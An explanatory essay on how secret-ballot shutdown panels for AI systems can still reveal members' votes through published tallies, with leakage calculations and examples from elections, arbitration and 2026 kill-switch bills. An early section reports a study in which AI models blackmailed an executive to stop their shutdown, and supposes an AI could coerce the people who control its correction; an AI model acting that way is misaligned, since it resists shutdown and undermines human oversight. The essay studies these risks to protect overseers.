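# How published results reveal individual votes on AI shutdown panels, and what can be done about it

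## Shutdown panels, secret ballots and people who threaten voters

A shutdown panel is a group of people who vote on whether to switch off, pause or change an AI system. The members might be company directors, government officials, judges, outside scientists or citizens drawn by lot. Few such panels exist, so most of the evidence about protecting their members comes from older institutions that vote in secret, such as public elections, juries and courts-martial, and from computer scientists who design electronic voting systems.

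People usually propose a panel so that such a large decision does not rest with one person, who may misjudge, panic or give in to pressure. Under majority rule, one member's failure does not normally decide the outcome. But outsiders can threaten or pay members one at a time, and when the vote is close, a single changed vote changes the decision. The usual remedy is a secret ballot. It works only if the published result does not reveal how members voted, and on a small panel the result often does.

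A *corrector* is a person with a vote on shutting down, pausing or changing an AI system. A *coercer* is anyone who uses threats or payments to change a corrector's vote.

### Who would lean on a corrector

Coercers can want either result. A government whose army or power grid depends on an AI system has a motive to keep it running, and a hostile government has a motive to get it switched off. Criminals who use the system for fraud would want correctors to vote against shutdown, while criminals who had bet against the developer's shares would want them to vote for it. A developer that pays a corrector's salary can coerce them more easily than any of these, because the corrector already knows what the developer can take away and a hint is enough.

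The AI system itself could also coerce voters. In *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, researchers gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. Many of the models found evidence that the executive planning to shut them down was having an affair, and threatened to expose it if the shutdown went ahead. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so it is poor evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it shows that a model can identify who controls its shutdown and find something to threaten that person with.

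Coercion would matter more under a longer-range proposal. Some AI safety researchers expect societies to hand parts of their administration to AI systems far more capable than today's, and want humans to keep a standing power to correct or dissolve such a system. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) addresses the technical problem of building a system that goes along with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though almost any goal gives a system some reason to resist being switched off. There is also the institutional question of who holds the power to correct it. If only a handful of people do, they remain targets for as long as the system runs. A system that helped to run public services might also have access to their records, contacts and past statements, which would make it an unusually well-informed coercer. Even if the system cooperated perfectly, other people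 could still threaten those who hold the power.

### Shutdown powers in late 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had gone rogue during a security test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Within days, two members of the US House of Representatives proposed a federal shutdown power (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Politicians in Washington and California had proposed several more by late November, but none of the proposals had become law.

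The most detailed text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine whether a serious incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If one had, the Secretary could order the company to cut off users or shut the system down. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. If it defied the order, it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

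This procedure involves no vote. Two officials advise the Secretary, who decides, and Congress receives a report on the determination behind each order, the actions ordered and the company concerned. The incidents that would trigger the power include "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a system. That wording seems to require an instruction already given, so a threat that frightens the Secretary into never giving one appears to fall outside it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

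Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has the same structure, according to the July summary from Trahan's office, *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). An unnamed "Secretary" would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Courts could review the order, and Congress would receive a copy and a twice-yearly report on the use of the power. No other federal body could restrict an advanced model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, which would rule out a separate federal panel for that purpose.

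In terms of leakage (what an outsider can learn about one member's vote from a published result), the two House bills amount to a panel of one. A secret ballot cannot protect a single decision-maker, because anyone who learns of the order knows who made the choice, and a coercer knows in advance whom to threaten.

Other federal proposals are vaguer about who would decide. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a SAFE AI Act. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" without specifying who would hold it or whether anyone would vote. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of a Senate draft that would let the government block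 a model's release, subject to challenge in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. That month Senator Bernie Sanders also unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Cabinet departments normally answer to one secretary, so this bill too points towards a single decision-maker.

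In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) on September 18, convening a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He also asked the group how companies and the state could ensure that they would be able to shut down a dangerous model. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived a "kill switch" idea from a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The recommendations came out two months later and are summarized in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

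The summary gives this power to "the state" and doesn't mention a voting body or published votes. Four outside experts advised on the report, but nothing in the summary suggests that they would vote on a shutdown. The state could act through the governor, an agency head or a board, and a coercer would face a different task in each case. The legislature now has to make that choice. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

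One proposed California ballot measure would have a commission of several members certify AI companies each year, delay some expansions of their systems' abilities and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. The measure appears in *All Initiatives*, a list kept by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO). The office's description of these powers leaves out how the commissioners would vote and whether the public would see the votes.

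Existing law would push a public commission towards open voting. The federal Freedom of Information Act requires every agency with more than one member to keep a public record of how each member voted in its final decisions. California's open-meeting law, the Bagley-Keene Act, requires state bodies to report each member's vote publicly. Legislators who wanted a shutdown commission to vote in secret would probably have to write and defend an exemption.

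Among companies, OpenAI has the closest thing to a working panel. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, can hold back a new model until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. When OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body in September 2024, it named Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair and Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other three members. The committee still had four members in November 2025, when the Associated Press interviewed Kolter. In late October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had made the committee's authority part of their agreements with OpenAI over the company's restructuring.

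The committee's best-documented power is over releases, which is narrower than a power to switch off a system already in use. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI identified the people who would decide, but it set out no voting rule and did not promise to publish votes. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. While such decisions stay secret, outsiders have no result from which to infer how anyone voted. Shutting down a system with millions of users would be much harder to keep secret, because those users would notice.

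### What a secret ballot protects

The secret ballot comes from public elections, and it keeps votes secret while they are cast and handled. The voter marks the paper alone in a booth. All the papers look alike, and officials mix them before counting, so nobody can match a paper to a person. The voter also leaves without a receipt, because some voters would like to prove how they voted, to collect a bribe or escape punishment. Without proof, a voter can promise a coercer anything and then vote freely, so the coercer has little reason to pay or threaten.

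None of this hides the count, which election officials publish so that the losing side can check that it lost. In a district of 50,000 voters, the count reveals almost nothing about how any one person voted. Publishing the count is much riskier on a panel of five, because each member casts a fifth of the votes. A coercer can learn something about a member's vote from the announced count alone, without bribing a clerk, hiding a camera or breaking any encryption.

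How much the coercer learns depends on what the panel announces. The *outcome* is only the decision whether to shut down. The *tally* is the number of votes on each side, and the *margin* is the gap between the sides, which people often write as 3–2. Anyone who knows the panel's size and the margin also knows the tally.

### A panel of five

Suppose five correctors sit on a panel. Each votes yes to shut an AI system down or no to leave it running, and three yes votes shut it down. The public knows who the five are and that all of them must vote. The ballots are secret, and nobody breaks that secrecy.

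Before the announcement, an outsider has some opinion about how a given member will vote, which may come from the member's speeches or employer, or may be just a guess. The probability the outsider gives to a yes vote at this stage is the *prior*, and the probability they give after seeing the result is the *posterior*. Leakage is what changes the prior into the posterior.

Suppose an outsider knows nothing about the five members and treats each vote as a separate coin toss, so the prior probability that any member votes yes is 50%. The five can vote in 32 combinations, all equally likely to this outsider, and 16 of them contain at least three yes votes. If the panel announces that it has shut the system down but releases no tally, only those 16 combinations remain possible. Any particular member voted yes in 11 of them, so the decision alone raises the probability for each member from 50%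 to a posterior of 11/16, or about 69%. A published tally can reveal more, and a 5–0 tally shows that every member voted yes.

In the same situation, a smaller panel's result reveals more about each member's vote. If a four-member committee, the size of OpenAI's, decided by simple majority and announced a halt, at least three members must have voted for it. Five combinations of votes are possible, and a given member voted yes in four of them, so the posterior probability that this member voted yes is 80%.

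The posterior alone can mislead as a measure of leakage. Suppose one of the five correctors has campaigned for years to have the system shut down, so an outsider starts with a 90% prior that this member will vote for shutdown and treats the other four votes as coin tosses. After a shutdown is announced, the posterior is about 95%. That is far higher than the 69% reached from a 50% prior, but the announcement added only about five percentage points. A coercer deciding whom to punish will look at the posterior, whether it comes from the result or from the campaigning. The panel's publication rules can change only what the result adds.

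## What a unanimous result discloses

Suppose the same five correctors vote on a shutdown and the panel publishes the tally, 5–0. The list of members is public and each member must cast one vote, so an outsider can be certain that everyone on the list voted for shutdown. A 0–5 tally would likewise reveal that all five voted no.

After a unanimous yes, an outsider knows that each member voted yes, whatever the outsider expected beforehand. Someone who gave a member a 90% chance of voting yes moves to 100%, and so does someone who gave that member a 2% chance. Leakage is therefore greatest for the member whose vote was most surprising. Suppose a corrector works for the developer and everyone expected them to oppose the shutdown. After a 3–2 tally, they could tell their employer that they had been in the minority, but after a 5–0 tally the employer would know that this was false.

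An outsider who knows who voted can infer each person's vote from a unanimous result. If members can be absent and the panel publishes a 4–0 tally without an attendance record, the outsider knows that nobody voted no but cannot be sure who voted yes. If the minutes list the four members present, the outsider can tell that those four voted yes.

### The homogeneity attack

Privacy researchers who study databases of personal records call this kind of inference a *homogeneity attack*. Before publishing patient records, a hospital may blur details such as age and zip code until each patient's description matches at least k − 1 others, a standard called *k-anonymity*. *ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Kifer et al., 2007) gives an example of how this fails. Alice sees an ambulance take her neighbor Bob to the hospital, and she looks for him in a published table of inpatients. Four records match his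 age, nationality and zip code, and she can't tell which is his. But all four patients have cancer, so she learns that Bob has cancer.

A panel of five that votes unanimously is a group of this kind, with k equal to five. The result reveals every member's vote without anyone matching ballots to people, so better shuffling or stronger encryption would not help. *A-COMPASS* (2026) defines the attack in two parts: everyone in a group has the same value for the sensitive attribute, and the attacker works out that a particular person belongs to the group. Alice needed to see an ambulance for the second part, but a coercer can simply read the panel's membership on its website.

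Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed that each group in a published table should contain several different values of the sensitive attribute. A hospital can regroup its records to meet that condition, but a unanimous panel has only one group of identical votes and can't reasonably require a member to dissent.

### Why a private voting system can still disclose every vote

A voting system can pass the standard test that computer scientists use for ballot privacy even though a unanimous tally reveals how everyone voted. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) describes the test as a game in which an attacker has to guess which of two elections took place. The elections are identical except that Alice votes yes and Bob votes no in the first, and they swap votes in the second. The attacker sees everything the system makes public, including the encrypted ballots, the tally and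 the proof that the count is correct. The system passes if no attacker with realistic computing power can do meaningfully better than guessing at random.

The rules of the game require both elections to have the same tally. Otherwise an attacker could win by reading the result, and any system that published a tally would fail. But this requirement also prevents the test from detecting anything the tally itself reveals. When all five correctors vote yes, swapping two of their votes changes nothing, so no attacker could notice the swap. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) points out that a system can satisfy the swap definition even when every voter makes the same choice and the attacker knows all the votes.

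This is a known limit of the definition of ballot secrecy. Keeler and Smyth's refined version explicitly excludes votes that someone can deduce by combining the published result with partial knowledge of how people voted.

*Defining Privacy for Weighted Votes, Single and Multi-Voter Coercion* (Dreier, Lafourcade and Lakhnech, 2012) makes a similar exception while addressing a different problem. At a shareholders' meeting, swapping the votes of a large and a small shareholder can change the result, so the swap test doesn't work. The paper instead requires that an attacker be unable to distinguish any two elections that produce the same result. This definition protects everything except what the result itself discloses. If Alice holds 66% of the shares and Bob holds 34%, the published percentages always identify both votes, but the system still meets the definition. A shutdown panel that gave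 its chair extra votes would have a milder version of this problem.

A supplier's proof that its software provides ballot secrecy shows only that the software reveals no more than the tally does, and a unanimous tally reveals every vote. This matters very little to voters in a large public election, because a big district is almost never unanimous. On a panel of five, however, unanimity may be the most common result.

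Jamroga and colleagues adopt a stricter standard, a form of *coercion resistance*. Each person must have a way to cast whatever vote they want without the attacker being able to tell that they disobeyed. A panel that publishes a 5–0 tally fails this standard, however good its cryptography, because a corrector whom the attacker ordered to vote no cannot hide having voted yes.

### How often a panel will be unanimous

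Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2025), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, give a formula for the number of votes that a published count can be expected to disclose to everyone with certainty:

E[R] = N Σ w_h^N

N is the number of voters, and w_h is the probability that a randomly selected voter chooses option h. If voters choose independently, the probability that all N choose option h is w_h^N. The sum of these probabilities over all options is the probability of a unanimous result. A unanimous result discloses all N votes, so the expected number of disclosed votes is N times that probability. With one voter, this expected number is always 1.

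For a panel that votes yes or no, the chance of unanimity is the chance that everyone votes yes plus the chance that everyone votes no. If five members vote independently and each is 90% likely to vote yes, the chance of unanimity is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%. The table gives the same calculation for other panels.

| Panel size | Each member 90% likely to vote yes | 70% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
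| 3 | 73% | 37% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 6% |
| 9 | 39% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 21% | 0.5% | 0.006% |

A shutdown panel would probably meet because something had gone wrong. If the evidence of danger were strong, the 90% column would be more realistic than the 50% column, which treats each vote as a coin toss and makes unanimity look like a minor problem for all but the smallest panels. At 90%, a unanimous result would reveal every member's vote about one time in five even on a panel of 15, and 66% of the time on a panel of four, the size of OpenAI's safety committee.

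As a panel grows, the expected number of disclosed votes can also rise before it falls. At 90%, the formula gives about 2.2 votes for a panel of three, 3.0 for five, 3.5 for nine and 3.1 for fifteen. Unanimity becomes rarer in larger panels, but each unanimous result exposes more people. An individual corrector's risk of disclosure is the chance of unanimity, which falls with every member added.

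These figures probably understate the risk, because they treat the votes as independent. Correctors would read the same incident report and argue about it before voting. Suppose half of all cases are clear, with each member 90% likely to vote yes, and half are ambiguous, with each member 50% likely to vote yes. Each member is then 70% likely to vote yes overall, but a panel of five would be unanimous about 33% of the time, compared with 17% in the table. For a panel of 15, the figure rises from 0.5% to about 10%. Shared evidence therefore removes much of the protection that a larger panel seems to offer.

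Kuriwaki and colleagues advise against using their model to predict how many votes a real election will disclose, partly because nobody knows the probabilities in advance. They counted disclosures in actual ballots instead.

### The count in Maricopa County

Their main case was the 2020 general election in Maricopa County, Arizona, in which 2,089,563 people voted. Ballots in the United States are anonymous, but the list of who voted is generally public. An observer can usually use it to sort voters into groups by precinct, voting method (by mail, in person or provisionally) and ballot style, meaning the set of contests they could vote in. If everyone in a group chose the same candidate, an observer with the list knows how each of them voted.

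The researchers used cast vote records, which are machine-readable files of the choices on each anonymous ballot. They rebuilt the results at several levels of detail and looked for unanimous groups in contested races. They counted a voter as exposed if a unanimous result could reveal at least one of that voter's choices across roughly 60 contests. They assumed that the observer had a complete list of voters, so their figures measure potential disclosure. They did not look for cases in which someone had actually used the results this way.

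If the county had reported results only by precinct, it would have exposed the votes of 19 voters (0.0009%). It actually reported by precinct and voting method, which exposed 1,088 (0.05%). Releasing every individual ballot would expose 3,492 (0.17%). The number rises because the groups get smaller. Ballot records identify precinct, ballot style and voting method together, so publishing them exposes no more votes through unanimous results than publishing totals for the same small groups.

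Provisional and federal-only ballots together made up 0.6% of all ballots but accounted for 86% of the exposed voters. Officials issue provisional ballots when, for example, a voter's name is missing from the precinct's list. Federal-only ballots go to Arizona voters who have not shown the proof of citizenship required for state elections. Among the 6,198 people who cast provisional ballots, 26.7% had at least one choice exposed, compared with 0.06% of those who voted by mail.

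Provisional voters are the study's closest match to panel members, since about a third of them fell into groups of five or fewer. The comparison is loose because they voted in dozens of contests, any of which could expose them, while a corrector votes on one question. But correctors would meet to discuss their votes, and provisional voters did not. The effect of group size still carries over to panels. The 2022 primary is evidence of this effect, since about a third as many people voted in the same number of precincts, and voters were two to five times as likely to be exposed.

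Abstentions reduced exposure considerably. Close to 40% of Maricopa voters left a typical judicial retention question blank (whether a sitting judge should keep the post), compared with 0.4% for president. The median retention contest had a disclosure rate about a thousand times lower than the presidential race, even though contests further down the ballot are often lopsided. One blank is enough to break unanimity. Kuriwaki and colleagues extend their formula to allow for this:

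E[R] = N (s^N + (1 − s)^N Σ w_h^N)

Here s is the chance that a voter abstains, and w_h now applies only to voters who don't abstain. On a five-member panel where each member who votes is 90% likely to choose yes, a 10% chance of each member abstaining would cut the chance of unanimity from 59% to about 35%.

A panel could use this by allowing blank ballots, but only if nobody knew who had cast them. If the minutes recorded that one member had stepped aside over a conflict of interest, a 4–0 tally would expose the other four votes just as a 5–0 tally exposes all five. Even when the blank is anonymous, a tally of four yes votes, no noes and one blank proves that nobody voted no, although each member can claim the blank. Kuriwaki and colleagues call this *negative revelation* and leave it out of their counts. It would matter a great deal to a corrector whom a coercer had ordered to vote no,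 because it would prove that the corrector had disobeyed.

### Decision rules that make the outcome unanimous

A panel that decides by majority can avoid announcing a unanimous tally by publishing only the outcome. Under two other voting rules, the outcome alone can reveal every vote.

Suppose first that all five correctors must agree before the system is shut down. A shutdown then proves that all five voted yes, even if the panel publishes no tally. *Privocracy* (Camponês, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works in a similar way. When someone tries to run a sensitive command on a computer system, a group votes privately on whether to allow it, and the command runs if the tally passes a threshold that the organization can adjust. The design assumes that the votes are counted inside protected hardware, which keeps the tally confidential. But if an organization required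 every voter to approve, anyone who saw the command run would know how each person had voted.

Suppose any one corrector can halt the system. If outsiders know that the panel held a ballot and see that the system is still running, they can tell that every corrector declined to halt it.

Cryptographers have studied one-member triggers as *anonymous vetoes*. Feng Hao introduced the problem in a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, using the example of a galactic council deciding whether to invade a planet. One delegate wants to veto the invasion but fears sanctions from the pro-war faction. *PriVeto* (Bag, Azad and Hao, 2019) presents a protocol in which the participants jointly compute whether at least one of them vetoed. In an earlier protocol, a participant who vetoed could work out whether anyone else had too. With the newer protocol, participants know only the answer and their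 own input.

The answer "no veto" means that every participant declined to veto. Bag and colleagues had to allow for this in their security proof, which considers one honest participant when everyone else colludes. They assume that at least one colluder vetoes, because otherwise the answer would equal the honest participant's input. In *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (2007), an adversary who sees no veto can likewise conclude that all the honest participants declined, with a chance of error as small as the designers choose.

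The next table compares the rules for a five-member panel that announces only its outcome, when an outsider initially gives each member a 50% chance of voting "yes". Under the one-member rule, "yes" means using the power to halt the system.

| Votes needed for shutdown | Posterior that a given member voted yes, after a shutdown | The same, if the system keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 48% |
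| Any three | 69% | 31% |
| Any one | 52% | 0% |

Under each of the two extreme rules, one outcome discloses every vote and the other discloses almost nothing. How often a panel would disclose every vote depends on how its members normally vote. With a one-member trigger meant for rare emergencies, it would usually do so. If each of five correctors had a 5% chance of halting the system on each ballot, about 77% of ballots would leave the system running and disclose all five votes. When someone did halt it, the outsider's probability for each member would rise from 5% to about 22%, which is enough to put all five under suspicion but not to identify anyone.

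The voting rule therefore determines which correctors are exposed. A rule that requires everyone's agreement exposes those who shut a system down to the developer or government that wanted it running. A one-member trigger shields those people but exposes the ones who left the system on, which would help a hostile state that had bribed a corrector to vote for shutdown and wanted to check whether they had. A one-member trigger also lets a single bribed or mistaken corrector halt the system.

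When one member's vote is enough to shut a system down, its continued running reveals that no member voted to shut it down, but only to outsiders who know that a ballot took place. If the panel meets without announcing it, they can't tell whether the members were ever asked to vote. If each corrector instead held a stop button that worked at any hour, anyone could see at any moment that none of them had pressed it, but not whether any of them had been asked to or had thought about it.

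## What a published margin discloses on a panel of three or five

A split vote gives each corrector some cover. After a 3–2 vote for shutdown, an outsider knows that three of the five members voted yes, but not which three. The amount of cover depends on the margin and on what the outsider already believes about the members.

### Members who look alike to the outsider

In the simplest case, an outsider has no reason to think any member more likely than another to vote yes. If k of the n members vote yes, the outsider's posterior probability that any given member did so is k/n. This is 67% after a 2–1 vote for shutdown, 60% after 3–2 and 80% after 4–1.

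The outsider's earlier opinion doesn't affect the calculation, as long as it was the same for every member. Someone who gave each of five members a 90% chance of voting yes would lower that to 60% after a 3–2 vote in favor. The rule also holds if members persuade or copy one another, because the tally still fixes the number of yes votes, and an outsider who can't tell the members apart has to give each the same chance of having cast one.

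Kuriwaki and colleagues apply the same rule to voters in a precinct. If 19 of 20 mail voters choose one candidate, each of the 20 has a 95% chance of having done so, and the researchers call this *probabilistic revelation*. If Maricopa County released every ballot, relaxing the standard from certainty to 95% would raise the number of exposed voters only slightly, from 3,492 to 3,829. But the 95% standard is too lenient for a small panel. No split panel with fewer than 20 members can reach it, so a 4–1 vote among five correctors would count as harmless.

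A split vote also fails to hide votes from some insiders. In a 4–1 vote, the one corrector who voted no knows that the other four voted yes. Kuriwaki and colleagues call this *local revelation*. They found that, with individual ballot records, it would add 2,798 Maricopa voters to those whose votes anyone could deduce. A coercer who gets the lone dissenter to talk learns all five votes.

Australia's central bank has published the margins of its monetary policy board's votes, without names, since July 2025. AAP's *RBA to air board's disagreement in meeting minutes* (2026) reports a 5–4 vote to raise interest rates in March 2026. By the k/n rule, each of the nine members had a 56% chance of having voted for the rise. But outsiders do not treat the nine as interchangeable. After a 6–3 vote to hold rates in July 2025, economists whose commentary appeared on Action Forex thought it unlikely that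 the outside members had all voted one way and the governor, deputy governor and Treasury secretary the other.

### Members with known leanings

Suppose a panel of three has one member from a safety regulator, one academic and one member from the company that developed the AI system. An outsider thinks the regulator's member is 90% likely to vote for shutdown, the academic 50% and the company's member 10%, and that they vote independently. The panel votes 2–1 to shut the system down. Exactly one member voted no, and it could have been any of the three.

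| Dissenter | Probability of this combination of votes | Posterior after the 2–1 result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's member | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 1% |
| Academic | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 10% |
| Developer's member | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 89% |

The three probabilities add up to 0.455, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The developer's member is the dissenter with probability 0.405/0.455, or 0.89, whereas the k/n rule would have given each member a one-in-three chance.

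The outsider learns little from the result about the developer's member, whose chance of having voted yes rises only from 10% to 11%. The academic loses far more privacy, with the chance of a yes vote rising from 50% to 90%. This is because the other two members usually vote on opposite sides, so the outcome is nearly always whatever the academic chose. If the panel had voted 2–1 against shutdown, there would be a 90% chance that the academic voted no. A panel of five protects the undecided member slightly more. With two members at 90%, two at 10% and one at 50%, a 3–2 vote for shutdown raises the chance that the undecided member voted yes to 82%.

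Commercial arbitration shows how this works on real panels of three. In disputes administered by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), each side commonly nominates one arbitrator and a third presides. ICC's *Dispute Resolution 2025 Statistics* (2026) reports 322 awards by three-member tribunals, 45 of them by a divided vote. A party's nominee dissented in 34 of those 45 cases, and the dissenter remained unidentified in the other 11. ICC's *Dispute Resolution 2024 Statistics* (2025) also reports 45 divided awards, out of 293. A party's nominee dissented in 39, and the dissenter was unidentified in six.

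Over the two years, every dissenter whose role ICC could identify was a party's nominee. If all three arbitrators had been equally likely to dissent, the presiding arbitrator would have dissented in about 24 of those 73 cases. Dissenters wrote opinions in 86 of the 90 divided awards, so most of them wanted the parties to know their views. Arbitrators who would rather hide a dissent may behave differently.

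An outsider who also knows which side lost can better guess who dissented. *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (van den Berg, 2015) examined about 150 awards and decisions in disputes between foreign investors and governments, and found that all 34 separate opinions by party-appointed arbitrators came from the loser's appointee. *Dissenting for career advancement* (Peinhardt and Miller, 2026) found a weaker pattern in a larger set of investment cases. In their first dissents, investors' appointees favored the investor 70% of the time, and governments' appointees favored the government 76% of the time. The paper suggests that the difference between the two studies may come from the choice of cases or from how each study classified the dissents.

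Charles Brower and Charles Rosenberg, whom van den Berg was answering, argued that appointees side with the party that chose them because they share its outlook, not because they depend on it. The reason matters for judging an arbitrator's integrity, but an outsider can predict the vote either way. If these findings carry over, a shutdown panel that reserved one seat for the developer and one for a regulator would give outsiders a similar clue to how those two members voted.

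### Measuring leakage before anyone votes

A posterior describes one member after one result. Someone designing a panel needs a figure that covers all the results the panel might produce, and Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, in *Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance* (2011), define one. They imagine an observer who sees everything that an election makes public and then has to decide which of two ways a particular voter voted. For a yes-or-no vote, their measure is:

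δ = the largest possible value of P(observer decides "yes" | the member voted yes) − P(observer decides "yes" | the member voted no)

The maximum is over every strategy the observer could use. If the public information is useless, the observer decides "yes" equally often in both cases and δ is 0. If it always reveals the vote, δ is 1. An observer who starts from a 50% prior and uses the best strategy is right with probability (1 + δ)/2, so a δ of 0.5 means guessing correctly three times out of four.

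Küsters and colleagues also use δ to measure coercion. In their example, a coercer pays a voter $100 if the coercer concludes that the voter obeyed, and might harm the voter otherwise. If δ is 0.8, obeying raises the voter's chance of being paid, or of being spared, by up to 80 percentage points. The two measures can differ in complicated voting systems, where a coerced voter may have ways to hide that an ordinary voter doesn't use. On a yes-or-no panel that publishes only its tally, they are equal if the members vote independently.

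### Calculating δ from a published tally

Take one corrector on a panel of five and let X be the number of yes votes among the other four. If the corrector votes yes, the published tally will show X + 1 yes votes, and if the corrector votes no, it will show X. When each colleague is 50% likely to vote yes, the probabilities are:

| Yes votes in the published tally | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
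| Probability if the corrector votes yes | 0 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| Probability if the corrector votes no | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 | 0 |

The observer does best by deciding "yes" whenever the tally is likelier after a yes vote than after a no vote, which here means three or more yes votes. That happens with probability 11/16 if the corrector voted yes and 5/16 if the corrector voted no. The difference, 6/16 or 0.375, is δ. (This strategy uses only which side won, so in this particular case hiding the margin would not reduce δ.)

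It is no accident that 6/16 is also the probability that the other four split 2–2, which is their most likely count. Call the most likely count m. The best strategy is to decide "yes" whenever the tally shows more than m yes votes, so δ is the sum of the differences between the two rows over those tallies:

δ = [P(X = m) − P(X = m + 1)] + [P(X = m + 1) − P(X = m + 2)] + …

Each bracket adds back the term that the previous one subtracted, so only the first term survives. This leaves δ = P(X = m), the probability of the most likely count among the other members. *How Private Is Your Voting?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) uses this cancellation to prove the two-option case, assuming that everyone votes independently with the same chance of voting yes. The cancellation also works when the other members vote independently with different chances of voting yes, because the probabilities of their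 possible counts still rise to a single peak and then fall.

The formula gives these values of δ:

| Panel size | Colleagues each 50% likely to vote yes | 70% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Adding members reduces δ slowly. Liu and colleagues show that for a large group of n voters, δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many voters.

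### Why predictable colleagues expose a member

An outsider who knew how the other four correctors voted could subtract their votes from the tally to work out the fifth. The observer imagined by Küsters and colleagues does this with the votes of anyone secretly cooperating with it. An outsider who can only guess the other four votes can't infer the fifth as reliably, and that uncertainty is the corrector's only protection. Colleagues who are each 90% likely to vote yes provide little protection.

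On such a panel of five, a coercer who wants a yes vote could promise to pay only if the result is 5–0. A corrector who obeys is paid if the other four also vote yes, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A corrector who disobeys is never paid, because their no vote rules out 5–0. A coercer who wants a no vote can instead threaten to punish the corrector if the result is 5–0. A corrector who obeys is then never punished, while one who disobeys has about a 66% chance of being punished.

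Colleagues can be predictable without agreeing. On the panel with the regulator's member, the academic and the developer's member, the academic's two colleagues cast one yes and one no 82% of the time. The academic's δ is therefore 0.82, almost the same as for someone whose colleagues are both 90% likely to vote yes. The other two members each have a δ of 0.5, because the academic's unpredictable vote partly hides theirs. A member's δ doesn't depend on their own prior. Balancing a panel with one committed member on each side leaves the neutral member with the least protection, even though it may look fair.

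### When members deliberate together

The formula assumes that members' votes are statistically independent. Liu and colleagues take this assumption from the mathematical theory of voting, where it is common, but it rarely fits a panel that deliberates. Peinhardt and Miller found that 86% of investment cases ended unanimously, although each side normally appoints one arbitrator. Three members with priors of 90%, 50% and 10% would be unanimous only 9% of the time if they voted independently.

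Many of those decisions may have been unanimous because the evidence was clear. Peinhardt and Miller also point to collegiality. A small circle of people gets most of the appointments, and arbitrators who want more of them need their peers to find them easy to work with. After a first dissent, arbitrators were 17 percentage points less likely to serve as a tribunal's president in a later case, but more likely to be appointed by one of the parties. The study can't show that the dissents caused either change. Correctors who expect to work together again might feel a similar pressure to agree.

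The formula can badly understate δ when votes move together. Suppose a corrector's four colleagues always vote as a bloc, half the time for shutdown and half against. Their most likely count has a probability of 0.5, so the formula gives a δ of 0.5. The true value is 1, because an outsider who knows about the bloc can work out the corrector's vote from any tally. If there are five yes votes or one, the corrector voted yes, and if there are four or none, the corrector voted no.

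Shared evidence has a milder effect, which can go in either direction. In the earlier panel of five, each member is 90% likely to vote yes in clear cases and 50% likely in ambiguous ones, or 70% overall. The table treats the votes as independent and gives a δ of 0.41, but the correct figure for an outsider watching a corrector who votes on the evidence is 0.56. It is higher because a yes vote suggests that the case was clear, and in a clear case the colleagues probably voted yes too, so yes votes coincide with high tallies more often than they would if the votes were independent.

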